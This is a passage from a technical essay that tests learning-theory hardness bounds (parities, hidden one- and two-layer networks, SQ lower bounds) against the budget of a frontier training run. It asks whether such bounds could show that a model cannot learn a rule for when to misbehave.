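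That failure doesn't extend to a frontier run. At 30 bits, averaging over roughly $2^{30}$ examples, or about a billion, reduces the noise to the size of the signal. If each token counts as an example, a run on 33 trillion tokens has about 30,000 times that many.

In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) report a failure at a much larger size, 169 bits. They drew 13-by-13 grids, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The bound predicts this failure for any realistic budget, although the network might have failed anyway with only 1,000 training images.

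They also point out that the variance bound applies only to the gradient averaged over all inputs, which contains almost no information about the target at any given setting of the weights. The bound doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because the gradients on a list of individual examples can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. A tiny signal leads to a failed run only if something drowns it out.

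### Signal, noise and rounding

Sampling error and rounding error can each hide the signal. Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples leaves a random error of about $G/\sqrt{b}$, and a computer rounds each number because it stores a limited number of digits. The signal is at most $G/2^{n/2}$, so it's easy to find the size $n$ at which this bound falls to the level of each error. The batch size and token count below are those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the rounding rows are for bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point, two number formats that training software commonly uses.

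| Source of error | Error relative to the gradient | Parity with a signal that small |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 significant bits | $2^{-8}$ | 16 bits |
| Averaging over one batch of 94.4 million | $2^{-13}$ | 26 bits |
| Averaging over all 33 trillion tokens | $2^{-22}$ | 45 bits |
| Rounding to 24 significant bits | $2^{-24}$ | 48 bits |

These limits are rough. Rounding errors partly cancel over many steps, so a signal below the rounding level isn't necessarily lost. But the 45-bit figure assumes the signal points the same way throughout training, and in practice its direction changes as the weights move.

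Rounding also matters for whether the SQ model applies at all. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, consider training in which every gradient entry lies between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds it to a multiple of $\rho$. For $T$ steps on $p$ parameters and a failure probability of $\delta$, they prove two things:

- If $b\rho^2 > C\log(Tp/\delta)$ for a certain constant $C$, an SQ algorithm can do anything the training run can do.
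- If $\rho < 1/(8b)$, training a suitably built network can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples, including ones that solve parity easily.

The second result works because the average answer to a yes-or-no question over $b$ examples is always a multiple of $1/b$. With fine enough rounding, the learner can recover the exact number of yes answers in the batch. It can then narrow the question until only one example satisfies it, and read off that example's bits.

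With a batch of 94.4 million, 350,000 steps, 1.6 trillion parameters and a one percent chance of failure, the logarithm is about 45. If $C$ were 1, the first condition would hold for a rounding step coarser than about $2^{-10.5}$. The second condition requires a step finer than about $2^{-29.5}$. Eight significant bits would put the run on the SQ side, as long as $C$ is below about 30. Twenty-four bits would put it in the gap between the two conditions, where neither result applies. These comparisons are approximate, because floating-point formats round relative to the size of each number, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed step. A run in the gap has only lost the guarantee that it can't beat SQ algorithms, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would beat them there.

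### What the budget buys

A network can exceed 45 bits if different parameters respond to different parities, so that each gradient step tests many candidates separately. By the SQ counting argument, though, a query with tolerance $\tau$ rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $2^{59}$ queries, each accurate to roughly $2^{-13}$, could rule out at most about $2^{85}$ candidates.

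That number is about the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because the number of queries is updates times parameters and $1/\tau^2$ is about the batch size. For a network that uses all its parameters on every token, this is the training compute divided by six. A run of $2^{89}$ operations could therefore rule out about $2^{86}$ candidates, so under the bound, it cannot reliably learn unrestricted parities much beyond 86 bits.

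An actual search would handle slightly fewer bits, because testing a candidate requires reading the input. A learner that spent one operation per input bit on each candidate would use up $2^{89}$ operations at around 82 bits, rather than the 89 bits suggested by counting candidates alone. The table applies the same calculation to sparse parities, where the learner knows that exactly $k$ bits matter. Its last column roughly estimates how many examples gradient descent on an ordinary network needs before it can detect the signal.

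| Hidden rule | Candidates | Operations to try them all | Examples for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 30 bits | $2^{30}$ | $2^{35}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Any subset of 45 bits | $2^{45}$ | $2^{50}$ | $2^{45}$ |
| Any subset of 82 bits | $2^{82}$ | $2^{88}$ | $2^{82}$ |
| Any subset of 100 bits | $2^{100}$ | $2^{107}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| 10 bits out of 100 | $2^{44}$ | $2^{51}$ | $2^{48}$ |
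| 3 bits out of a million | $2^{57}$ | $2^{77}$ | $2^{40}$ |
| 4 bits out of a million | $2^{75}$ | $2^{95}$ | $2^{60}$ |

With a million input bits, reading the input adds 20 to the base-2 exponent. This puts a parity of four bits over the budget, even though the number of candidates alone is well within it.

Parity on 10 of 100 bits is a borderline case. Trying every candidate would take about $2^{51}$ operations, a tiny fraction of the budget. But for the neuron with equal starting weights from the previous section, the exact formula for majority (with 101 bits, since it needs an odd number) gives gradient entries of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for the relevant bits. The random error falls to that size after about $2 \times 10^{14}$ examples, roughly six times the number of tokens in the training set. Sparser starting weights might make up the difference, since the search in some neurons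 would then cover fewer bits.

For this family of rules, the bound constrains frontier runs even for small inputs. Eleven characters of text, at eight bits each, hold 88 bits, and a frontier model can read far more text than that. If a dangerous behaviour required computing an unknown random parity of 100 bits, and training met the theorem's assumptions, the safety argument would work.

That hardness depends heavily on the assumption that the learner is an SQ algorithm. Gaussian elimination solves the 100-bit problem from little more than 100 clean examples in about a million operations. Abbe and Sandon cite a theorem that learning parities takes either memory on the order of $n^2$ bits or exponentially many examples. At 100 bits, that is about 10,000 bits of memory, which 625 weights of 16 bits each could hold. A frontier network has plenty of room for Gaussian elimination, but the problem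 remains hard because gradient descent is unlikely to find that algorithm.

### When the constants are missing

The parity calculation gives a threshold size because the number of candidates is known exactly. When a theorem leaves a constant $c$ in the exponent unstated, the threshold depends on $c$. With a budget of $2^{89}$ operations, the threshold is $n = 2^{\sqrt{89/c}}$ if learning takes $n^{c\log_2 n}$ operations, and $n = 2^{89/(ck)}$ if it takes $n^{ck}$.

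| Constant $c$ | Threshold for $n^{c\log_2 n}$ | Threshold for $n^{ck}$ with $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 10,400 | 230,000 |
| 0.1 | 960 million | $6 \times 10^{26}$ |

A theorem that gives the cost only as $n^{\Omega(k)}$ is compatible with every row of the last column, and with any rows that could be added below. It gives no threshold size until someone works out the constant $c$ in the exponent. Barak and colleagues state the hardness of sparse parity as $\Omega(n^k)$ queries in the SQ model and as $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps for gradient descent. Only the first can be compared with a budget, and only if the constant in front is known.

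An algorithm that provably succeeds gives an upper bound on the exponent. Barak and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn a $k$-bit parity from about $n^{k+1}$ examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced this to about $n^{k-1}$. Their method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries too small to distinguish from noise. Each example supplies one query per weight, so $n^{k-1}$ examples amount to about $n^k$ queries, which matches the SQ lower bound's dependence on $n$ up to logarithmic factors.

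With a million input bits, improving the bound from $n^{k+1}$ to $n^{k-1}$ divides the number of examples by $10^{12}$. Both bounds are $n^{O(k)}$, but for a three-bit parity the old one gives about $2^{80}$ examples and the new one about $2^{40}$, which is below $2^{45}$.

These estimates are still rough, because the result from Kou and colleagues requires $2^{\Theta(k)}$ neurons and omits a power of $\log n$, which could easily be a factor of around $2^{12}$ at $n = 10^6$. Their formula also treats $k$ as fixed, which matters when $k$ is large. For 10 bits out of 100, $n^{k-1}$ is $2^{60}$, whereas the calculation for a single neuron gave $2^{48}$. They differ mainly because $n^{k-1}$ counts ordered choices of bits, and order doesn't affect a parity.

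### Getting a constant out of a proof

Finding an unstated constant requires going back to the last inequality in the proof that still shows every quantity, substituting the run's values, and solving for $n$. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) is a good example because it contains both an explicit inequality and a simplified theorem that follows from the same technique.

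The inequality covers gradient descent with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each weight at every step. It uses two quantities. *Cross-predictability* is the average squared correlation between two rules drawn at random from the class, which is $2^{-n}$ for unrestricted parities. *Junk flow* is the total of the gradient steps that the network would take if its labels were coin flips. If each batch has $m$ examples, then

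$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{junk flow}}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \text{cross-predictability}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The junk flow is at most $\gamma T A\sqrt{p}$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the largest value a gradient entry can take. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained for 350,000 steps, so $T\sqrt{p}$ is about $4.4 \times 10^{11}$. If the noise is as large as the largest possible update to a weight ($\sigma = \gamma A$) and each gradient is an average over all possible inputs (so $1/m$ disappears), the inequality keeps accuracy below 51 percent once $n$ reaches 182.

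For parities, Abbe and Sandon can replace the power $1/4$ with $1/2$. If the rest of the inequality stays the same, that lowers the threshold to 91. Their simplified theorem for parities allows fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and holds "for all sufficiently large $n$". A run of 350,000 steps meets the condition on steps only from $n = 185$, and we can't tell from the theorem whether 185 is large enough. The three calculations give different results for the same parity problem because of how much precision the proof loses.

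Using the actual batch size of 94.4 million for $m$ has an even larger effect. The $1/m$ term then dominates, and the inequality doesn't limit accuracy in this run, because it allows 100 percent accuracy at every $n$ unless the noise is about nine billion times the largest possible update.

Parity may still be hard to learn at 100 bits. A loose proof gives a lower bound well below the resources learning actually requires, so a rule below the threshold size may still need far more than a frontier training run has.

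In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced each bit with a 28 by 28 pixel image of a line, and the line's slope, up or down, gave the bit's value. The network saw several images at once and had to predict the parity of their values. Training on the parity label alone worked for one or two images and failed completely for three.

For an idealized version of the task, with $k$ images of $d$ pixels each, they prove that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most $G^2$ times $\big(\sqrt{k\log d/d}\big)^k$, up to constants. With three images of 784 pixels and those constants set to 1, this is about 0.4 percent of $G^2$. A signal of that size could be detected with a few hundred examples, so this estimate gives no reason to expect failure at three images. But the signal-to-noise ratio they measured in the actual network was so small that noise and rounding could hide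 the signal completely.

### Only examples that carry the rule count

The estimates so far count every token as an example of the hidden rule, but most documents in a text corpus have nothing to do with any particular rule. If only one document in a million contains an example of it, the $2^{45}$ examples shrink to $2^{25}$, and the largest unrestricted parity that gradient descent could detect drops from 45 bits to 25. Only about $2^{69}$ of the $2^{89}$ operations go to relevant documents. That is enough to try every candidate parity on up to about 63 bits, but no longer enough to learn a parity of three bits out of a million, which takes $2^{77}$ operations.

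The loss of 20 bits assumes that the other documents don't interfere, as would be the case if the parameters learning the rule had zero gradient on unrelated text. If those parameters respond to all text equally, the signal in the average gradient becomes a million times weaker while the noise stays the same. Compensating takes $10^{12}$ times as many documents, so the loss is 40 bits.

An example also takes up more than one token. At one token per bit, a 100-bit input uses 100 tokens, so 33 trillion tokens hold about $2^{38}$ examples. With million-bit inputs, the same corpus holds only 33 million examples, or about $2^{25}$. Gradient descent needs about $2^{40}$ examples to find three relevant bits among a million, so the corpus is large enough only for a parity of two bits, which needs about $2^{20}$.

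If one document in a million contains an example of the rule and each bit takes one token, the limit for unrestricted parities falls from 45 bits to about 20. These corrections apply to a rule scattered through general pre-training data. If a developer instead fine-tunes a model on a dataset in which every example follows the rule, the factor of a million no longer applies, and the relevant budget is the size of that dataset.

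## Learning the function of a hidden network: which size grows

Some hardness theorems look closer to deep learning than those about computing the parity of 100 random bits, a task a language model is unlikely to need. In these theorems, a small neural network with unknown weights produces the labels, and the learner has to match its outputs on new inputs. The inputs are usually *Gaussian*, meaning that each one is an independent draw from a bell curve, and the labels contain no errors. The computation required grows with the size of the hidden network and its inputs, whereas developers mostly enlarge the learner and its training data. The theorems may therefore support the safety argument less than they seem to, even if gradient descent fails under these favorable conditions.

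### A wave hidden in a sum

Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, construct hard targets by adding up an unknown subset of the $n$ inputs and applying a function that rises and falls periodically as the sum increases. A single hidden layer of sigmoid units, each a smooth step from 0 to 1, can produce this wave. One unit switches on where a bump begins, and another switches off where it ends. The *sharpness* $s$ sets how steep the steps are, and the wave's period is $4/s$.

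Their main theorem holds for every $n$ and every $s \ge 1$, on these terms:

- **Inputs:** independent draws with variance 1 from any log-concave distribution, a family that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution.
- **Target:** a network with about $s\sqrt{n}$ hidden units, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.
- **Error ruled out:** beating the best constant guess by $1/\sqrt{t}$, with probability at least one half.
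- **Tolerance:** each answer can be off by as much as the random error in an average over $t$ examples, where $t$ is at least a constant times $s^2 n$.
- **Cost:** at least $2^{\Omega(n)}/(\lambda s^2)$ queries, where $\lambda$ limits how fast a query can change with the label.

The theorem rules out even weak learning, and it holds for learners of any architecture. Its weakness is the tolerance, because a learner that averages over many more than $s^2 n$ examples gets more accurate answers than the theorem allows for. With the constant set to 1 and $s = 1$, the theorem doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batch of 94.4 million tokens for any target with fewer than 94.4 million inputs. Goel and colleagues make the same objection, that the result can't rule out gradient descent with large batches.

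Song and colleagues also trained networks on these targets, with 50, 100 or 200 inputs and eight values of $s$ from 0.01 to 2. The learners had one, two or four hidden layers of $4n$ to $8n$ units and trained on 50,000 examples in batches of 64 to 256. For each target, the paper reports the best test error over all these settings. Above about $s\sqrt{n} = 5$, which is a sharpness of 0.5 for 100 inputs, the trained networks did no better than a constant guess.

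The theorem predicts that there is a threshold in $s\sqrt{n}$ but doesn't say where. At the measured transition $s$ is below 1, outside the theorem's range, and $s^2 n$ is only 25, less than the smallest batch. For Gaussian inputs we can estimate the location directly. If half of the inputs count, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/2}$, which at $s\sqrt{n} = 5$ is close to one full wave. The sum then lands at an almost random point of the wave, and the highs and lows cancel in any average. For a cosine wave of the same length, the correlation between the label and any product of a few inputs contains the factor

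$$e^{-\pi^2 s^2 n/16}.$$

This factor is about 0.02 at $s\sqrt{n} = 2.5$ and about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at $s\sqrt{n} = 5$. An average over 50,000 examples has a random error of about 0.004, which exceeds the factor once $s\sqrt{n}$ passes about 3. Averaging over 33 trillion examples would raise that threshold only to about 5. The estimate is rough because a network can pool evidence from many such products, which may explain why the measured transition comes later than 3. Still, it suggests that these targets stay hard for a frontier run with Gaussian inputs, even though the theorem no longer covers that case. Song and colleagues mention independent work by Ohad Shamir, who proved an exponentially small bound on the gradient for a related family of smooth functions with Gaussian inputs.

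### Parity with Gaussian inputs

Goel and colleagues removed the restriction on batch size by using a different target network, which depends on $k$ of the $n$ inputs. It has $m = 2^k$ hidden units, one for each way of assigning plus and minus signs to those $k$ inputs. Each unit adds the $k$ inputs with its own signs, and its output weight is the product of those signs. Reversing the sign of any one of the $k$ inputs therefore reverses the sign of the output, just as flipping a relevant bit changes a parity. This makes two targets that depend on different sets of inputs exactly uncorrelated.

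The formal theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and hidden units that are either sigmoids or ReLUs. A *ReLU* outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem applies to learners that use *correlational* queries, which average the label times some function of the input, as gradient descent on the squared error does. For every $k$, there is a tolerance of $n^{-\Theta(k)}$ at which such a learner needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ queries to reach an advantage of $1/\exp(k)$. For targets with labels of +1 and −1, Goel and colleagues extend the bound to all statistical query (SQ) algorithms.

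The proof for these two-label targets also contains a count with no hidden constant in it. A learner with tolerance $\tau$ needs about $\binom{n}{k}\tau^2$ queries to reach any advantage of at least $2\tau$. Here is that count for 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of $2^{-13}$, roughly the accuracy of an average over one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches:

| Hidden units in the target | Relevant inputs | Candidate targets | Queries needed |
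|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| 1,024 | 10 | $2^{78}$ | $2^{52}$ |
| 4,096 | 12 | $2^{91}$ | $2^{65}$ |

The informal theorem put almost no constraint on the number of queries needed to learn the target with 1,024 hidden units, whereas this count requires about $4 \times 10^{15}$. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $2^{59}$ queries, the count doesn't rule out learning that target, but it does rule out learning the one with 4,096 hidden units, even though that target is tiny compared with a learner of 1.6 trillion parameters.

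Goel and colleagues ran experiments at a much smaller size, with 14 inputs. In one, the target had 128 hidden units, and the learner had 640 hidden units and 10,241 parameters. The learner trained on 6,000 examples until its training error was close to zero, but its test error stayed high. This result is consistent with their lower bound, as they say, but it is weak evidence for it. There are only 3,432 candidate targets at this size, and an average over 6,000 examples is accurate enough that the count above requires less than one query. The learner also had more parameters than training examples, so it may have failed on new inputs because it memorized the old ones.

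### How small a hard target can be

In that construction, every additional relevant input doubles the number of hidden units. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, get a similar growth in difficulty from far fewer units. Their target depends only on the input's projection onto a two-dimensional plane in $d$-dimensional space, and the learner doesn't know which plane. They combine $2k$ ReLUs in the plane so that the target is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to $k-1$. Targets on two different planes are then almost uncorrelated with each other.

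The theorem covers networks with $k$ hidden units, Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and arbitrary output weights. To get below a certain constant error, a learner restricted to correlational queries must either use queries accurate to $d^{-\Omega(k)}$ or make at least $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ of them. By the reasoning in the proof sketch, two random planes in 1,000 dimensions typically have a closeness of about 0.03, and for a target with 20 hidden units the correlation is about the tenth power of that, or $10^{-15}$. Leaving constants aside, a learner would need on the order of $10^{15}$ examples to detect this correlation, about 30 times the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data.

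Twenty hidden units can therefore be enough to make a target hard to learn. As with sparse parity, though, the computation required is superpolynomial only if $k$ grows with the number of inputs. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first algorithm that efficiently learns every such network from Gaussian inputs when the number of hidden units is constant.

The signs of the output weights also matter. If they are all positive, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues can learn the network from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, in time polynomial in $d$ plus a term $(k/\epsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ that depends only on the number of units and the error $\epsilon$. The algorithm averages the label times products of two inputs. Positive weights rule out the cancellation between units' contributions that the hard targets rely on, so these averages reveal which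 directions the target depends on.

Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, measure the target by its degree as a polynomial. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that gradient descent can match the best approximation of degree $k$ with $n^{O(k)}$ hidden units and about as many examples and steps, even if it trains only the output weights. They also give a family of degree-$k$ targets for which any SQ algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ queries, unless its tolerance is very small, although about $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the target. The degree of the target therefore determines how large the learner has to be. When the target is itself a sigmoid network, the exponent in their upper bound depends mainly on the length of its hidden weight vectors rather than the number of hidden units. This fits the experiments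 by Song and colleagues, where steeper waves were harder to learn, because long weight vectors make a unit steep.

For targets with real-valued outputs, none of these bounds covers every SQ algorithm at every polynomial batch size. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) does, using targets with two hidden layers. With $d$ Gaussian inputs and a target whose size is polynomial in $d$, reaching a squared error of $1/\text{poly}(d)$ requires either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than every inverse power of $d$. This bound applies only to reaching low error and does not rule out weak learning.

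The proof hides an ordinary parity inside the network. Steep units turn each Gaussian input into a bit according to its sign, and other units push the output towards zero whenever an input is too close to zero to convert reliably. To do this, the network must be larger than any polynomial in the number of bits. Chen and colleagues then add irrelevant inputs until the network's size is polynomial in the total number of inputs. That is legitimate in an asymptotic proof, but it makes the target networks enormous whenever the parity has enough bits to be hard to learn. If the network needed $b^{\log_2 b}$ units to hide a parity of $b$ bits, 100 bits would take about $2^{44}$ units, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro has parameters.

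They also prove a similar result for all efficient algorithms, assuming that a problem used in lattice encryption is hard. For somewhat deeper targets, they show that under a cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can learn the target, even if it can choose its inputs and see the exact outputs. But they point to an existing SQ algorithm that learns networks of any depth without bias terms. Its complexity is polynomial in $d$ when the size of the target and the error are fixed, whereas their lower bound requires the target to grow with $d$.

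### What scaling changes

All these bounds compare a requirement with a budget. The target and its inputs determine the requirement, and the training run determines the budget. Most of what developers increase is on the budget side:

| Quantity | Where it enters | How |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the learner | Budget | One query per parameter in each update |
| Depth and design of the learner | Neither | The bounds hold for every architecture |
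| Number of updates | Budget | More rounds of queries |
| Batch size | Budget | More accurate answers |
| Training tokens | Budget | Larger batches or more updates |
| Compute | Budget | Pays for all of these |
| Context length | Requirement | More inputs that the target could depend on |
| Relevant inputs, hidden units and steepness of the target | Requirement | More candidates, or weaker correlations between them |

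A better architecture doesn't help. The learner's weights depend on the target only through the answers it receives, and for nearly all candidate targets those answers can be the same as if the labels were coin flips. This is true for both a Transformer and a network with one hidden layer.

A larger learner makes more queries per update, but this helps little. In the table for 1,000 inputs, increasing the target's hidden units from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the number of queries needed by about 7,400. To make up for this with parameters alone, the learner would need about 7,400 times as many parameters.

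An asymptotic theorem lets the target grow, but in frontier training the budget grows while any particular target stays the same. For example, giving the next model more parameters doesn't make the condition under which a model would misbehave depend on more inputs. A budget that keeps growing will eventually exceed what any fixed target requires, even if the requirement grows superpolynomially with the target's size.

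Context length is the exception. Suppose each token supplies one input, and a rule depends on 3 tokens that could be anywhere in the context. Extending the context from 10,000 tokens to a million multiplies the number of candidate rules by about a million. For a rule that depends on 12 tokens, the factor is about $10^{24}$, far more than any recent growth in training compute. But the size parameter rises only if the rule could depend on any position. If the learner's design or the data restrict the rule to the last 50 tokens, the number of inputs is 50 however long the context is.

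### A theorem about language models and majority votes

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that would bear more directly on the safety argument. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, written as +1 and −1, and the label is the majority vote of $k$ of those bits. The learner doesn't know which bits vote. The size parameter is $d$, and $k$ is a fixed fraction of it. One theorem covers a number of examples polynomial in $d$, and another covers an exponential number. In both, the squared error supposedly stays close to 1 after polynomially many gradient steps, which is no better than always answering 0.

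The paper's model has little in common with a deployed language model. It has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and its attention depends only on the tokens' positions, not their content. A fixed function $\phi$ turns the resulting weighted average into the output. Since $\phi$ gives the same result for a number and its negative, flipping every bit leaves the output of a single pass unchanged, but it reverses a majority vote. No choice of weights therefore lets the model represent a majority vote, so it can't learn one.

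The theorems don't use any of these details, however, and the paper presents them as valid for any differentiable model. Its general inequality can be evaluated for a particular run. With $N$ examples, $T$ steps, and an output gradient of length at most 1, the proof's own choice of precision gives a bound that says something only if

$$N > 64\,d\,T^4.$$

Unusually, more data strengthens the claim of hardness, because the proof relies on many examples to make chance correlations between the candidates small. For 1,000 bits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 350,000 updates, the inequality requires about $10^{27}$ examples. With 33 trillion examples, the bound could apply only to the first 150 updates.

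A more serious problem is that the theorems appear to be false. Suppose 50 of 100 bits vote, and we train a linear model, which multiplies each bit by a weight and adds the results. The correlation with the label is about 0.11 for each voting bit and zero for the others. Starting from zero weights, one full gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets each weight to its bit's correlation. The squared error is then about 0.37 and stays close to that as the number of bits grows, whereas the theorems require it to approach 1.

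In the proof, the training procedure can receive the average gradient over all possible sets of voters, which contains no information about the right set. Even with only this average, the squared error is about 0.68, because the majority of all 100 bits predicts the majority of any 50 of them reasonably well.

The error seems to come from carrying over a proof about parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, and Chen, Shi and colleagues treat different majorities as uncorrelated too. But two random sets of 50 voters out of 100 share about half of their members, and their majorities agree about two thirds of the time. The proof also assumes that, for almost any input, about half of the possible sets give the answer +1. When 55 voters are +1 and 45 are −1, a typical imbalance, about 88 percent of the sets give +1. A guess that gets some of the voters right therefore scores better than one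 that gets none, which gives a learner a hint that is missing with parity.

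## Parity made easy by different data, starting weights or intermediate steps

By the calculation above, a run of $2^{89}$ operations can't reliably learn an unknown parity of much more than 86 bits. That limit assumes uniformly random inputs, a learner that receives only averages, and labels that give only the final answer. If one of these assumptions fails, the number of operations needed to learn the same parity can become polynomial in the number of bits, and the limit no longer applies at any size. Several papers have kept parity as the target and changed one training condition at a time.

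### A network built to run another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon showed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that learns parity. They choose starting weights that make the network act as a small computer. Each training example changes some weights that serve as memory, and the network computes the parity from them. The starting weights don't depend on which parity produced the labels, so they don't contain the answer. The method tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights at every step, and that amount is enough to prevent any statistical query (SQ) algorithm from learning parity.

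Abbe and Sandon used one example per step. For larger batches, Abbe and colleagues relied on the fine rounding described earlier, which lets the learner recover individual examples from batch averages. The learner needs several answers from the same batch, because one yes-or-no answer per batch isn't enough to imitate every algorithm, even if that answer is exact.

The proof allows $10m(n+1)/\delta$ batches to extract $m$ examples of $n$ bits with failure probability $\delta$. Gaussian elimination needs about 110 examples to learn a 100-bit parity. For an even chance of success ($\delta = 1/2$), that comes to about 220,000 batches, fewer than the 350,000 updates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run with that many updates could learn the parity if it had the right network and fine enough rounding, ignoring the unstated constant for converting batches into gradient steps.

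The usual reply is that nobody trains such a network. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* describes the construction as "sufficiently contrived", and Abbe and Sandon themselves see no obvious practical reason to use SGD as a substitute for a general learning algorithm. Another of their theorems suggests that the construction is delicate. They add a little noise to the starting weights and each step, then shrink the learning rate and increase the number of steps in proportion. As long as the gradients stay bounded, accuracy on parity falls towards chance. Ordinary training usually still works with smaller, more numerous steps, so it probably works differently from the construction.

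The reply is a good reason to doubt that a frontier run contains a hidden Gaussian elimination. But the construction means that any proof that SGD can't learn parities has to assume something about the network, its starting weights or its arithmetic. Anyone who applies such a proof to a particular run has to check that the assumption holds for that run.

### Starting weights of +1 and −1

The parity of all $n$ input bits is a single known function, so the SQ bound doesn't imply that it is hard to learn. Whether an ordinary network learns this parity depends on the starting weights, as *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows for networks with one hidden layer.

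Suppose every weight $w_i$ of a hidden neuron starts at +1 or −1, and let $m$ be the number of positions where $w_i$ and the input bit $x_i$ differ. Then

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = n - 2m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_i x_i = (-1)^m \prod_i w_i.$$

The neuron's sum therefore determines $m$, and $m$ determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. The output layer can learn to combine these neurons in one step of gradient descent on its weights if the network has on the order of $n^4$ hidden ReLUs, or $n^2$ if each ReLU's output is capped. At 100 bits, that is 100 million or 10,000 neurons, leaving constants aside. For *almost-full* parities, which omit a few of the bits, the exponent for uncapped ReLUs rises by two for every two omitted bits, so the network can stay fairly small only when few bits are missing.

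If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the sum can take almost any value and no longer reveals $m$. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent then does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, for every parity on at least half of the bits. They also consider intermediate cases, adding Gaussian noise to weights of +1 and −1. The full parity is still learnable when the noise has a standard deviation of order $1/n$. They expect learning to fail above some constant noise level, but prove only the part of the argument that concerns the hidden layer. Whether learning succeeds at noise levels between these two is an open question.

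The difference comes from the size of the signal. With weights of +1 and −1, a neuron's firing correlates at about 0.04 with the parity of all 101 bits, which a few hundred examples can detect. For Gaussian weights, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities* proves that the average squared correlation with a parity of $k$ bits is below $6e^{-k/4}$. At 101 bits, detecting a correlation that small takes at least several billion examples.

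The same paper derives from this a lower bound for any fixed parity, with explicit constants. For 1,000 hidden units, starting weights of standard deviation 1 and 350,000 steps, the theorem applies to the full parity on about 2,080 bits or more. It also assumes that the noise at every step is as large as the starting weights, far more than in ordinary training. Networks fail on much smaller parities in practice, so the theorem gives a plausible cause of the failure but greatly overestimates the size at which it begins.

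Barzilai and Shamir (2026) conclude in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that the SQ explanation of why SGD struggles with parity "appears to be incomplete". One reason is that SQ bounds allow for worst-case errors, while SGD's errors are random. They also list other problems where SQ bounds are too pessimistic about standard methods, including tensor PCA (finding a hidden direction in a noisy multidimensional array).

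They then prove lower bounds for plain SGD on single examples, without added noise. When the gradient carries little information about the target, the first layer's weights move roughly at random. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with the one that matters, and while the overlap is that small, the gradient stays uninformative. The general theorem applies to any network whose first layer is linear, including Transformers, as long as rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. For periodic targets, such as the waves that Song and colleagues hid in a sum, it implies that SGD on a two-layer network needs more than polynomially many examples. Some targets are therefore hard for ordinary training even without the SQ assumptions, but the constants in the bound are unstated, so it gives no threshold size.

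### Inputs that give away the relevant bits

With uniformly random inputs, no single bit is correlated with a parity of two or more bits. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, change only the inputs. Half of them are still uniformly random. In the other half, the $k$ relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. Since $k$ is odd, the label in that half equals the value the relevant bits share. Over the whole dataset, each relevant bit agrees with the label 75 percent of the time, and each irrelevant bit agrees half the time.

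With the new inputs, a few hundred examples are enough to identify the bits that matter in a parity of 11 bits out of 100. With uniform inputs, gradient descent needed about $2^{48}$ examples for 10 bits out of 100. The learner still has to compute the parity of the bits it has found, so the problem isn't trivial. Daniely and Malach prove that linear classifiers on fixed features still fail on the new inputs unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in $k$.

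The guarantee that a neural network succeeds is also asymptotic, so it has the same weakness as the lower bounds. With $q$ hidden neurons (up to a factor of two), the error bound includes the terms $k^8/\sqrt{q}$ and $qk/\sqrt{n}$. If the constants are 1 and $k = 3$, reducing each term to 0.1 takes about four billion neurons and inputs of about $10^{22}$ bits.

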